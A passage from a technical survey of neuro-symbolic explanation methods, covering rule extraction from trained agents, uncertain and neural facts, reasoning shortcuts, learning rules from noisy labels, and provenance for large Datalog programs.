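The next test was DoorKey, the grid game with a key and a locked door that SR-DQN also played. Garrido-Merchán extracted programs from networks trained on an 8 × 8 grid and ran them unchanged on other sizes. The programs had a median of nine rules and returns of 0.947 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 × 16 grid, about the same as the networks. Decision trees that used the coordinates of objects did moderately well at 8 × 8 but scored zero on the other sizes. The trees' tests, such as whether the agent is in column 5 or beyond, mean something different on a grid of another size.

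Decision trees that used the same predicates as the Prolog programs transferred just as well, so the advantage came from the predicates, not the logic program. Garrido-Merchán wrote one of these predicates, `nav`, by hand. It searches for the shortest path around walls and locked doors on a grid of any size. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of describing objects by their relations from the benefit of having a route planner. A fairer test would have given the same planner to trees that used coordinates.

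A reader can also find a fault in one of the DoorKey programs without running it. Its rules make the agent toggle the door whenever it faces the door, with or without the key. If the agent faces the locked door without the key, it has no path to the goal, so no earlier rule applies. Toggling does not open the door, so the agent keeps trying until time runs out. The high returns suggest that this rarely happens.

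The remaining tests have no objects to relate to each other. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; in Acrobot, it swings up a two-part arm; and in LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft. The observations are four, six and eight numbers, respectively. The method divides each number's range into B intervals, and the rules test which intervals the current values fall into. For example, one Acrobot rule applies a positive force if one angular velocity is at least 0.148 and the other is below −0.022.

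The first LunarLander programs learned only from situations that the network had encountered. They crashed, even when they agreed with the network in most of those situations, because a small mistake took them to states they had not learned about. Garrido-Merchán then let each program play, recorded what the network would have done in the states the program reached, and learned the rules again with these examples. The results with this correction, along with those for DoorKey, were:

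| Task | Rules | Agreement with network | Network's return | Program's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 9 | 91% | 0.966 | 0.950 |
| CartPole, B = 2 | 9 | about 90% | 489.8 | about 210 |
| CartPole, B = 12 | about 120 | over 95% | 489.8 | 479.6 |
| Acrobot, B = 12 | about 85 | over 95% | −84.3 | −84.7 |
| LunarLander, B = 12 | about 300 | about 78% | 221 | 155 |

The DoorKey program and the nine-rule CartPole program agreed with their networks about equally often, but the DoorKey program lost less than 2% of the return, while the CartPole program lost more than half. Small errors add up when an agent has to keep a pole balanced, but an agent in a grid can often recover from a wrong move.

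Adding rules solved the problem in CartPole, but 120 rules are much harder to read than nine. Garrido-Merchán proves that the list can grow far longer. If the boundary between two actions runs diagonally through a d-dimensional space, the number of grid cells it crosses is proportional to B^(d−1). Doubling B then multiplies the number of cells by 8 in CartPole and by 128 in LunarLander. The programs in the table are much smaller than this worst case, but LunarLander still needed about 300 rules to recover part of the network's performance.

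A logic program is also not always the best readable replacement. On CartPole, decision trees outscored the rule lists by over 75 points on average across the values of B. Moving the thresholds to where a tree would put them did not close the gap on average.

### Rules that only describe the agent

Veronese and colleagues use their rules to describe trained agents, not to replace them, so they report the rules' activation rate rather than the return the rules would earn as a policy. The activation rate for an action is the share of the times the agent chose that action in which the rules would have led to the same choice.

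Veronese and colleagues ran one of their tests in a simulated warehouse where two robots deliver shelves. The rules' activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% by the end. The rules for picking up or putting down a shelf improved a lot, while those for moving and turning hardly improved. The researchers' explanation is that a robot can often replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns.

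Another reason may be that the vocabulary has no predicate for which way the robot is facing. The predicates give the direction and distance of shelves, goals and other robots, and what the robot is carrying. If "north" is a compass direction, these predicates are not enough to determine whether moving forward will take the robot towards a shelf in the north.

The activation rate also does not count the times a rule recommends an action the agent did not take. It considers only the occasions on which the agent took a given action, so a rule that recommended moving forward in every state would score 100% for that action. The learning algorithm discourages such rules, because each example also lists the actions the agent did not take, but judging how well rules describe an agent still requires knowing how often they make these wrong recommendations.

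### When the strongest rules are not the program

Rules learned with weights may not have the same meaning once somebody removes the weights. Suppose training produced these two rules, and the robot stops if their combined weight reaches 0.6:

```
0.4   stop(R)  if  near(R,P), person(P)
0.4   stop(R)  if  near(R,P), moving(P)
```

If Ana walks past, both rules apply, the total is 0.8 and the robot stops. If she stands still, only the first rule applies and the robot drives on. Keeping only rules with a weight of at least 0.6 leaves an empty program, so the robot never stops, even when Ana walks past. If both rules are kept without their weights, the robot stops for her even when she stands still.

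The obvious repair is a single rule that requires a moving person. But the weighted rules can also apply to different objects. If Ana stands still while a cart rolls past, and both are near the robot, the total is again 0.8. An exact translation therefore needs two variables:

```
stop(R)  if  near(R,P), person(P), near(R,Q), moving(Q)
```

P and Q can be the same object or different ones. Even this translation assumes that each rule counts only once. If a rule counts once for each object it applies to, two people standing still would also stop the robot, and the program would need another rule for that case.

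The result also depends on how the program combines the values. The formula a + b − ab gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64, so the robot still stops. Taking the maximum, as Prabhakar and colleagues do in their last step, gives 0.4, and the robot drives on. A printed list of rules and weights is therefore incomplete without the formula that combines the values.

In simple cases like this, one can always write an exact program without weights by adding a rule for every smallest combination that reaches the threshold. But there can be too many combinations to read. With 20 rules that each have a weight of 0.1, any six reach a threshold of 0.6, which gives 38,760 combinations. Listing only the strongest rules would be shorter, but it would not describe the policy faithfully.

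For a single decision, a trace can avoid this problem by keeping the weights. It would list each rule that applied, with the objects involved and the rule's contribution, followed by the total and the threshold. When Ana walks past, the trace would show two contributions of 0.4 and a total of 0.8. If the weighted rules compete with rules for other actions, the trace has to include those too, because the robot will drive on if that action scores higher than stopping. A person could check such a trace with simple arithmetic, but predicting what the robot will do in a new situation would take more work than with r1 and r2.

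### Explaining the network or replacing it

What an extracted program explains depends on whether the agent runs the program or the original network. If the network still chooses the actions, the program's trace is wrong wherever the two choose differently, which in LunarLander would be about one situation in five. A designer could run both and show the trace only when they agree, but users would then get no explanation in many cases where the network does something unusual.

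Even when the program and the network select the same action, they may do so for different reasons, as with the Pong agents. The trace of a DoorKey program might show that the agent turned left because `nav` found that the shortest path to the key began with a left turn, while the network may have learned only which way to turn in similar views.

If the designer switches off the network and lets the Prolog program choose the action, the trace describes the computation that produced that action. It no longer matters whether the network would have chosen the same one, but the designer has to decide whether the program is good enough to use. Replacing the network lowers the return by 0.016 points in DoorKey and leaves nine rules to read, while in LunarLander it lowers the return by 66 points and leaves about 300 rules.

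## Noisy inputs and neural perception

Even when a logic program chooses every action, a neural network may supply some of the facts it uses. A neural predicate is one whose truth value a network computes. In the corridor, `person` would be a neural predicate if the robot used a network to recognize people in camera images.

Suppose Ana has gone home and left her coat on a stand in cell c. The network misclassifies the coat as Ana, so the program receives `at(ana,c)` and `person(ana)`. Rules r1 and r2 fire and the robot stops. The trace is identical to the one the program would produce if Ana were standing there, so it gives a false reason for the stop even though every step in it is valid.

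A reader who works backwards from `stop(robot1)` ends at the fact `person(ana)`, but the log does not contain the reason the network produced that fact. Finding the reason requires examining the network.

Missed detections are harder to notice in the log than false ones. If the neural network overlooks a person, the program receives no fact about that person, no rule about that person fires, and the log does not mention them. A second sensor can help, because PyReason logs a contradiction when two sources disagree, but it does not help if both make the same mistake.

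### Combining uncertain facts

Recognition networks usually output a score and not a plain yes or no. Suppose the robot's facts have these values:

```
at(robot1,b): [0.95,1]     next(b,c): [1,1]
at(ana,c):    [0.9,1]      person(ana): [0.85,1]
```

The designer lets r1 and r2 accept uncertain conditions and give their heads a combined value. To do this, the rules need a formula for "and". Aditya and colleagues list three well-known ones. For two values a and b, they are the minimum of a and b, the product a × b, and the Łukasiewicz formula, max(0, a + b − 1). Logicians call such formulas t-norms. They give the robot's conclusions these lower bounds:

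| Formula | `near(robot1,ana)` | `stop(robot1)` |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.85 | 0.70 |

If the robot brakes only at 0.8 or above, it stops under the minimum and drives on under the other two, even though the sensors, facts and rules are the same in all three cases.

The right formula depends on what the numbers mean. If they are the exact probabilities of the four facts, the probability that all four are true is between 0.70 and 0.85. The Łukasiewicz formula gives the lowest possible value and the minimum gives the highest. The product is correct if errors in the facts are independent, but they may not be. Fog, for example, makes it harder both to locate Ana and to recognize her as a person. A network's score may not be a probability, since a network that outputs 0.85 isn't necessarily right in 85% of such cases. The designer has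 to check this on test data.

The choice matters more in longer derivations. With ten conditions at 0.9 each, the minimum is still 0.9, while the product is 0.35 and the Łukasiewicz formula gives 0.

A threshold also affects what the log contains. Suppose the designer adds a rule for the brakes:

```
r3:  brake(R)  if  stop(R):[0.8,1]
```

Under the product, the log has a row that raises `stop(robot1)` to [0.73,1], but no row for `brake(robot1)`. A reader who knows r3 can compare 0.73 with 0.8 and see why r3 did not fire. If the designer instead adds a threshold to r2 by requiring `person(P):[0.9,1]`, the row for `stop(robot1)` disappears too, because PyReason logs only changes and a rule that misses its threshold changes nothing. To find out why the robot hit Ana, a reader then has to know which rule should have fired and compare its conditions with the values at the time.

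### From a classifier's score to a fact

*Machine Learning Model Integration with Open World Temporal Logic for Process Automation* (Aditya, Leiva and colleagues, 2025) describes how PyReason gets facts from a trained network without changing the network. The software runs the network, converts its raw output into a score for each class, and turns the scores into facts. For this last step, the designer sets a threshold that scores must pass and decides whether the score sets the lower bound of the interval, the upper bound or both. The designer can also choose a "snap value" that replaces the score.

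With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.85 for "person" produces the fact `person(ana):[0.85,1]` if the score sets only the lower bound. With a snap value of 1, the bounds become [1,1], and the 0.85 no longer appears in the fact. A score of 0.45 produces no fact, so the atom remains unknown. Snapping can therefore turn a small difference between two scores near the threshold into the difference between "unknown" and "certainly true". In both traces printed in the paper, the network's facts enter the program at [1,1].

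One of these traces comes from a welding example. A network examines an image of each weld, and two rules, each with a delay of one step, respond to any gap it finds. The first starts a repair, and the second marks the part as defective if the gap remains during the repair. While `gap` has the value [1,1], PyReason runs the network on a new image every 0.5 seconds. For the second of the five parts, the trace shows a gap, a repair, another gap and a defective part. For the third, the repair works.

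A reader can easily follow these steps, but the log would look the same if the network had mistaken a shadow for a gap. The polling condition triggers a second look after a false alarm, but not when the network classifies a bad weld as good. Even the second look may not help, because a shadow that is still there half a second later will probably cause the same error.

The other example is a card game in which the program draws as many cards as it can without exceeding 42 points. An ace counts 3, a numbered card 6 and a face card 9. A network identifies each card, and the program draws again if at least one remaining card would keep the total within the limit. In the printed run, the first six cards add up to 36. The program calculates a 0.239 risk of losing on the next draw, because 11 of the 46 remaining cards are face cards. The seventh card brings the total to 42, and the program stops.

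One of the seven cards was the jack of spades. If the network had read it as a ten, the program would have counted 39 points at the end instead of 42. An ace would still have seemed to fit, so the program would have drawn again, although any card would have lost the game. The trace would show a risk of 42 in 45, which is correct for the misread hand but not for the real one.

This trace also shows that an annotation need not be a degree of truth. After six cards, the lower bound for the player's hand is 0.666693. The digits after the decimal point are the card values (6, 6, 6, 6, 9 and 3), which the program stores this way so that it can add them.

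### Probabilities from several proofs

ProbLog is a logic programming language in which each uncertain fact is true with a given probability, independently of the others. Every combination of true and false facts is a possible world, and the probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the worlds in which the program can derive it.

Suppose two figures are standing in cell c, and the robot is certain of their positions. The probability that the first, Ana, is a person is 0.6, and for the second, Ben, it is 0.5. There are four worlds:

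| Ana is a person | Ben is a person | Probability | Robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.2 | No |

The probability of `stop(robot1)` is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, so a robot with a threshold of 0.8 stops. The proof through Ana has a probability of only 0.6, and the one through Ben only 0.5. Neither would have stopped the robot by itself, so a correct explanation has to include both. PyReason's operator Γ instead intersects the intervals from the two proofs. Ana's gives [0.6,1] and Ben's gives [0.5,1], so the result is [0.6,1] and the robot drives on, unless the designer writes a function that combines the two values differently.

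ProbLog also counts a fact only once if a derivation uses it twice. With the four uncertain facts from before, the conditions of a rule that requires both `near(robot1,ana)` and `stop(robot1)` hold with probability 0.73, because the program can derive `stop` only if it can also derive `near`. Multiplying the values of the two conditions would count the shared facts twice and give 0.86 × 0.73, or about 0.62.

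DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the probabilities of some facts from a neural network. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, write its output as

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) × P(c | x)

Here x is the input, such as an image, and y is the answer. The sum runs over every combination c of concepts, which are the values of the neural predicates. The network computes P(c | x) and the rules determine P(y | c).

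In a standard test, the input is two handwritten digits and the answer is their sum. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 5, and gives the second the reverse. The probability that the sum is 8 is 0.6 × 0.6 for 3 + 5, plus 0.4 × 0.4 for 5 + 3, which equals 0.52.

The network can learn to read digits even if the training data contain only their sums. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the correct sum more probable. But for a sum of 8, it can do that by raising the probability of 3 + 5 or of 5 + 3, and the sum alone does not show which is right.

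### Right answers from wrong concepts

An even simpler task is to tell whether two images, each of a 0 or a 1, show different digits. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gives the right answer for all four possible pairs, so more examples would not correct the mistake.

Marconato and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. It fits the answers in the training data as well as any solution can, but its concepts do not have their intended meaning. An earlier paper from 2023 introduced the name, and theirs gave the first detailed analysis. Evans and Grefenstette had already seen the effect in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), the preprint that introduced differentiable inductive logic programming. Their system had to learn from images whether one number comes directly before another. It learned to read each digit n as 9 − n, so 3 and 4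 became 6 and 5, and then used the rule for "comes directly after". They found the result intriguing because it illustrated how arbitrary symbols are.

Shortcuts are more worrying in a car. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the research, describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the training data label only the correct action, the network may learn to output `red_light` for pedestrians as well. The car then stops at the right times, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is a valid derivation from the false premise that the light is red.

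The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose the same network is used in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on.

Mistaking a coat for Ana is an isolated error, which a person may catch by comparing the trace with the camera image. A shortcut is systematic, and it doesn't lower the task score the designers measure. The overview also points out that people tend to assume a symbol means what its name suggests, because it does in ordinary logic programs. In the corridor program, the designer wrote both the predicate `person` and the fact `person(ana)`. With a neural predicate, the designer chooses only the name, and training determines what the predicate responds to.

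### Counting shortcuts before training

Marconato and colleagues (2023) show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be a combination of true concepts, β(g) the answer that the rules give for it, and α a mapping from the true concepts to the ones the network outputs. The mapping gives the right answers if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. One mapping that always passes is the correct one, which leaves each concept as it is. Any others are shortcuts. This count covers only mappings that always turn the same true concepts into the same output. It also assumes that the true concepts can be recovered from the input and that the rules give only one answer for each combination.

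Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built a program that counts reasoning shortcuts without training a network. They applied it to two tasks with three binary digits. In the first, the answer is whether all three digits are 1, and in the second, it is whether the number of 1s is odd. When the training data includes every combination of digits, the first task has 6 shortcuts and the second has 24. With a single training example, the second has 192, and the first has 48 or 336 depending on that example's answer.

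*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its example, a network must recognize four digits from the results of additions, and swapping two digits still satisfies every constraint. Pedestrians and red lights are interchangeable in the same way under the car's first rule. The ambulance rule breaks the symmetry, but by then the network has already learned its concepts.

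### How common shortcuts are and what reduces them

Marconato and colleagues measured how often training leads to a shortcut. For each of three methods of combining rules with a network, they trained models on the digit sums, using data that contained every pair of digits, until 30 models gave nearly perfect answers. Between 82.9% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. None did when the network processed each digit separately.

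This remedy was not enough when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, all either two even or two odd digits. The table gives DeepProbLog's results on this task and on photographs of real traffic, where the model chooses among four driving actions using 21 concepts. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model predicts something that isn't there or misses something that is.

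| Task | Training | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, 16 pairs | Answers only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Digit sums, 16 pairs | With three remedies | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Real traffic | Answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Real traffic | With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the first row, the model usually gets the sum right but almost never recognizes a digit correctly. The three remedies in the second row were correct labels for some concepts, a penalty if the concepts did not contain enough information to reconstruct the image, and a penalty for using only a few of the possible concept values. None of these worked on its own for DeepProbLog. In a separate test, the model's concept score was 0 when it was trained on sums alone, 37.6 when it was trained on products alone, and 99.8 when it was trained on both at the same time.

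In the traffic task, the labels improved the concepts but made the answers slightly worse. A designer who compared only the answers would choose the model without the labels, whose explanations are less reliable.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested how models cope when the rules change, using simulated traffic scenes with an ambulance that may pass red lights. DeepProbLog's F1 score for the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Logic Tensor Networks, a method that uses t-norms, fell from 0.82 to 0.72. An ordinary neural network fell from 0.93 to 0.47, but a model that used CLIP to process the images fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. Explicit rules therefore did not reliably help a model cope with new ones.

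Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive and, in the worst case, requires labels for every combination of concepts. The overview adds that labels from large pretrained models may contain many errors. Sometimes a designer can add a rule instead. If the program states that a light can't be red and green at once, a network can no longer report a pedestrian as a red light when the actual light is green. This works only if the training data contain such scenes. Another check is to train several models and compare their concepts. If the concepts differ, at least one model has learned a shortcut, but a match does not prove that the concepts are right.

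*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tries to reduce the number of labels needed. Its networks classify an input by comparing it with prototypes, which are representative points for each concept. The paper reports very good results with few labels on difficult tasks from the benchmark suite. Its theoretical argument assumes that inputs with the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation, which seems more likely for handwritten digits than for people partly hidden behind parked cars.

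How the rules connect to the network during training also matters. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) puts the rules and constraints into a single matrix. It distinguishes models that satisfy the constraints without doing the intended task from models that learn the wrong concepts from biased data. It also compares how different t-norms pass corrections back to the network. In the corridor example, the minimum t-norm would correct only the score for `person(ana)`, because it is the lowest of the four, while the product would correct every score that came from the network.

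Agents that learn from rewards may have the same problem. GRAIL, for instance, learns what its predicates mean from the reward in each game, and a wrong meaning that leads to the same actions as the right one would earn the same reward.

### Learning rules from mislabelled examples

Traditional inductive logic programming looks for rules that cover every positive example and no negative ones, so one wrong label can rule out the correct program. Differentiable inductive logic programming minimizes the total error instead, so it can accept a few mistakes in the examples if the rules fit the rest.

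Evans and Grefenstette tested this by moving a share of the positive examples to the negative ones and vice versa. These are the mean squared errors on test data for four of their six tasks:

| Wrong labels | Less than | Member of a list | Son | Connected in a graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.079 |
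| 30% | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.250 |

They concluded that their method was robust to wrong labels and that earlier methods were not. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) disputed the claim about earlier methods. It tested ILASP3, a system that searches for rules and can leave an example unexplained for a penalty, on five of the same six datasets. The paper argues that when most of the labels are wrong, a learner should find the opposite of the original rule. Given mostly wrong labels for "less than", ILASP3 learned "greater than or equal to". A method can therefore tolerate wrong labels without training weights.

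*Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples* (2021) extended the weighted approach to data such as lists and trees. With 10% of the training labels wrong, the method's test error stayed below 0.05 on both tasks in the noise experiments.

In these experiments the labels could be wrong, but a camera also makes the conditions uncertain. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) tests a method for both problems. For each condition that might belong in a rule, the program learns the probabilities of including it, negating it and leaving it out. It then combines the conditions' values with a weighted average in which low values count far more than high ones, so the result is close to the minimum. With a sharpness setting of 10, the values 0.9 and 0.4 combine to about 0.40, while multiplying them gives 0.36. Ten conditions at 0.9 combine to 0.9, while multiplying them gives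 0.35.

On artificial data with uncertain conditions and correct labels, this formula gave an average accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.76 when the same system used products. Evans and Grefenstette had found the product better than the minimum on 10 of their 20 tasks, equally good on 9 and worse on 1. On the task of learning to recognize even numbers, all their runs succeeded with the product, compared with 44% with the minimum and 52% with the Łukasiewicz formula. But the facts in that comparison were all either true or false. Multiplying ones and zeros gives the exact result for "and", while multiplying many values between 0 and 1 gives a number close to 0, which makes it hard to identify during training which condition was wrong.

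Sharifi and colleagues flipped between 5% and 45% of the labels. ANDRE's average accuracy on the three sets of rules was between 0.71 and 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for DFORL, an earlier differentiable method. ANDRE recovered 9 of the 14 correct rules. An agent that used the learned program would log each rule it applied, including any wrong ones, but the log would not show which rules the learner had missed.

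The system also uses a probability threshold to choose which conditions to print in the rules, and Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold can affect borderline cases. As with the weighted stopping rules, the printed rules may then differ from what the system computed during training.

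## Large domains: grounding, long traces and many proofs

The corridor program has four constants, and its log has six rows. A program with thousands of constants can require too much computation, produce too long a log, or allow too many different explanations for a single conclusion. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. An engine can compute its conclusions quickly and still produce a log too long to read, and a log of only a hundred rows can allow a million explanations.

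### Computing the conclusions

With N constants, a rule with k variables has N^k ground versions. With 100,000 constants, a two-variable rule has 10^10 ground versions, and r1, which has four variables, has 10^20. An engine that checked a million ground rules per second would need almost three hours for the two-variable rule and about three million years for r1.

Engines avoid most of this work by matching a rule's conditions against atoms they already have, as PyReason did for r1, one condition at a time. In a corridor of 100,000 cells, the facts contain only 99,999 pairs of neighbouring cells, so `next(X,Y)` rules out nearly all of the 10^10 possible pairs.

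It can also help to rewrite the rules. Zhao, Koutris and Deep, in *Evaluating Datalog via Structure-Aware Rewriting*, do this for Datalog, a logic programming language for querying databases. Their method rewrites a program to produce the smallest possible grounding before evaluating it. A small example shows why rewriting can save work. This rule has four variables:

```
far(X,W)  if  next(X,Y), next(Y,Z), next(Z,W)
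```

These two rules lead to the same conclusions about `far`, but each has only three variables:

```
two(X,Z)  if  next(X,Y), next(Y,Z)
far(X,W)  if  two(X,Z), next(Z,W)
```

With 100 cells, the number of ground rules falls from 100 million to 2 million. But the trace contains the predicate `two`, which the designer didn't write, so somebody has to explain it to the reader or translate the trace back into the designer's original predicates.

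Memory can also run out. A binary predicate over 100,000 constants has 10^10 ground atoms, and storing an interval of two 8-byte numbers for each would take 160 gigabytes. Mukherji and colleagues avoid this by creating atoms only when a rule fires. Their engine doesn't need to store atoms that still have their starting value of [0,1]. One of their examples uses the rule that a person born in a city is a citizen of the city's country. From `bornIn(ben,miami)` and `cityIn(miami,usa)`, the engine derives `citizenOf(ben,usa)`. Three constants and three binary predicates allow 27 ground atoms, but the engine stores only these three.

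The engine can create constants in the same way. When the patrol car from their other example moves left, the engine creates a constant for the place it reaches, along with atoms that describe the place and put the car there. The designer doesn't have to list every place in advance, which would be impossible in an unlimited area. Mukherji and colleagues call this Skolemization, after a technique in logic for naming an object that a formula requires to exist but doesn't identify.

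They attribute the saving to the open-world assumption, but the engine needs only a default value for atoms it hasn't stored. A closed-world Datalog engine also stores only the atoms it has derived and treats the rest as false. The saving is therefore relative to software that grounds most of the program before reasoning, including earlier versions of PyReason.

Creating atoms on demand used up to five orders of magnitude less memory than full grounding in a simulation of moving agents. Mukherji and colleagues also tested it on four large collections of facts. It always saved time and memory there, but the savings shrank as more constants, rules and reasoning steps connected almost everything to everything else.

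The rule that two people are friends if they have a friend in common shows how this happens. Suppose 100,000 people have ten friends each, which gives a million atoms, counting each friendship in both directions. After one round of applying the rule, a person can have 100 friends, and after two rounds 8,200. After three rounds, everyone may be friends with everyone else, in which case the engine has to store almost all of the 10^10 possible atoms.

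### Storing two numbers instead of a proof

Efficient grounding does not shorten the log, because the log has a row for each change, not for each ground rule the engine considered. If everyone becomes friends with everyone, the log has about 10^10 rows, and reading them at one per second would take more than 300 years. The rows can also be long, because with `atom_trace` on, the row for a new friendship lists every friend the two people have in common at that point.

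Zhao, Subotić and Scholz (2020), in *Debugging Large-scale Datalog*, describe a way to store much less. They added it to Soufflé, an open-source Datalog engine that programmers use to analyse software. Soufflé stores only two numbers with each atom and builds a proof tree when somebody asks for one.

One number identifies the rule that derived the atom. The other is the height of the atom's lowest proof tree, meaning the number of rule applications on the longest path from the conclusion down to a fact. Facts have height 0. For a derived atom g, the height is

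h(g) = min over all ground rules with head g of ( 1 + the largest height among the rule's conditions )

If r2 had no delay, Soufflé would store `near(robot1,ana)` with r1 and height 1, and `stop(robot1)` with r2 and height 2. To explain the stop, it would take r2, replace R with robot1, and search the stored atoms with a height below 2 for a P that makes both `near(robot1,P)` and `person(P)` true, which would give Ana.

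The limit on height matters when a program's rules allow circular proofs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a program that works out which objects a variable can refer to. The software it analyses contains the lines `b = a` and `a = b`, so each variable can refer to whatever the other can. A proof about b can go through a and back to b any number of times, so there are infinitely many proof trees. Soufflé's search always moves to atoms of lower height, so it can't loop and always ends at facts.

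The tests used two large programs. Doop, which analyses Java software, has about 850 rules and derived up to 26 million atoms per run. Ddisasm, which turns compiled software back into assembly code, has 1,020 rules and derived up to 285 million. The table shows how much more time and memory Soufflé needed when it stored the two numbers.

| Test | Runtime | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Doop, simpler analysis (average) | 1.24 × | 1.44 × |
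| Doop, more precise analysis (average) | 1.31 × | 1.46 × |
| Ddisasm (average) | 1.39 × | 2.60 × |
| Ddisasm, worst case | 2.20 × | 3.37 × |

Across all tests, the averages were 1.31 for runtime and 1.76 for memory. In the worst case, memory use rose from 24 to 82 gigabytes. Most of the extra memory in Ddisasm went to additional indexes, which Soufflé needs to search quickly for the conditions of a rule. One relation needed nine indexes instead of three.

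This overhead is small compared with that of storing the proofs themselves. In an earlier experiment, storing each atom with the atoms that a rule had used to derive it took up to 100 times as much memory, even though the test had only 2,000 atoms. PyReason's `atom_trace` records the same kind of information, which may be why its developers warn about memory.

Another option is to choose the question before the run and store only the proofs that match it. Zhao and colleagues found that the two approaches differed by at most 2% in runtime and memory on Doop. But choosing the question first means running the program again for every new question, and the most precise Doop analyses can take days. With the two numbers stored, a person can ask about any conclusion after a single run.

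### Proof trees too large to read

Soufflé builds proof trees quickly, at less than a millisecond per node on average, but their size is a problem. For randomly chosen conclusions in Doop, the top 20 levels could contain more than 15,000 nodes, and some full trees were more than 300 levels high. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the number of nodes grows by a factor of about 1.466 per level. At that rate, a tree with 200 levels would have around 10^33 nodes.

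Almost all of those nodes would be repetitions, because Doop derived at most 26 million different atoms. A proof tree repeats the whole proof of an atom every time the atom occurs. Drawing each atom once, with arrows from everything that depends on it, would remove the repetition but could still leave millions of atoms.

Soufflé therefore shows a few levels at a time, and the user chooses which branch to open next. In one example, a programmer omits a condition from a rule, and the program wrongly concludes that two variables can refer to the same object. The user opens two levels, sees one suspicious atom among the conditions, opens two more levels below it, and finds the faulty rule. This works if the user can recognize a suspicious atom. A user who keeps opening the wrong branches may read hundreds of valid steps without finding the fault.

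The tree that Soufflé rebuilds is also not always the derivation that first led to the conclusion. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2019), the preprint of the same work, gives an example in which the engine first derives an atom with height 7. In the next round it finds another derivation with height 3 and replaces the stored rule and height. The rebuilt tree then follows the second derivation, which is a valid proof but not how the engine first reached the conclusion. A PyReason log keeps the original order of events, so it is the better record of what the engine did, though the lower tree is usually easier to use for understanding why the conclusion follows.

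Soufflé still had this feature in 2024, according to *Programming with High-Level Abstractions* (2024), a volume of workshop papers. In *Interactive Debugging of Datalog Programs*, Pacak and Erdweg (2024) instead built a debugger that lets a programmer step through a Datalog program. It works backwards from a question, as Prolog does, and shows the execution state at each step. If the program normally runs on an engine that works forwards from the facts, these steps also differ from the ones that produced the answer.

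### A million explanations for one conclusion

Even a small program can have too many explanations to list. Suppose the robot has to pass through a row of doors, and each door opens with either a badge or a code:

```
d1:  open(D)  if  badge(D)
d2:  open(D)  if  code(D)
d3:  pass(D)  if  first(D), open(D)
d4:  pass(E)  if  pass(D), after(E,D), open(E)
```

The robot has a badge and a code for every door. With one door, two minimal sets of facts explain why the robot can pass, one with the badge and one with the code. A set is minimal if removing any fact from it means the conclusion no longer follows. Each further door doubles the number of sets, so n doors give 2^n sets, which is 1,048,576 for 20 doors.

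The log for 20 doors has only 100 rows, counting 60 facts, 20 rows for `open` and 20 for `pass`. If the engine applies d1 before d2, every `open` row names d1, since d2 changes nothing afterwards. A reader who follows the log back from the last door finds a proof that uses 20 badges and no codes. The proof is correct, but the reader might think the robot would be stuck if one badge stopped working.

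The number of explanations can grow even when nothing happens, if they have to account for absent facts. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno and Schulz, 2018) reviews several kinds of justification. One kind, the off-line justification, is a graph that links each true or false atom to other atoms that account for its value. An atom may be false because a condition of its rule is false.

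Take a lamp that stays on until somebody switches it off:

```
on(L), one step later,  if  on(L), not off(L)
off(L)                  if  pressed(L), works(L)
```

Here `works(L)` means that the lamp's switch works. Suppose the switch is broken and nobody presses it. At each step, either fact is enough to make `off(L)` false. If an explanation names one reason per step, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to explain why the lamp is still on after ten steps, and over a million after twenty. Yet the lamp hasn't changed, and most people would just say that nobody switched it off.

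### Checking whether a set of facts is an explanation

Nobody can read a million explanations, so a person may want to check one candidate instead. Calautti, Livshits and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, studied how hard this check is. They call the set of facts at the bottom of a proof tree its support. The why-provenance of a conclusion is the collection of supports from all its proof trees. This collection is finite even when there are infinitely many trees, because a finite database has only finitely many subsets.

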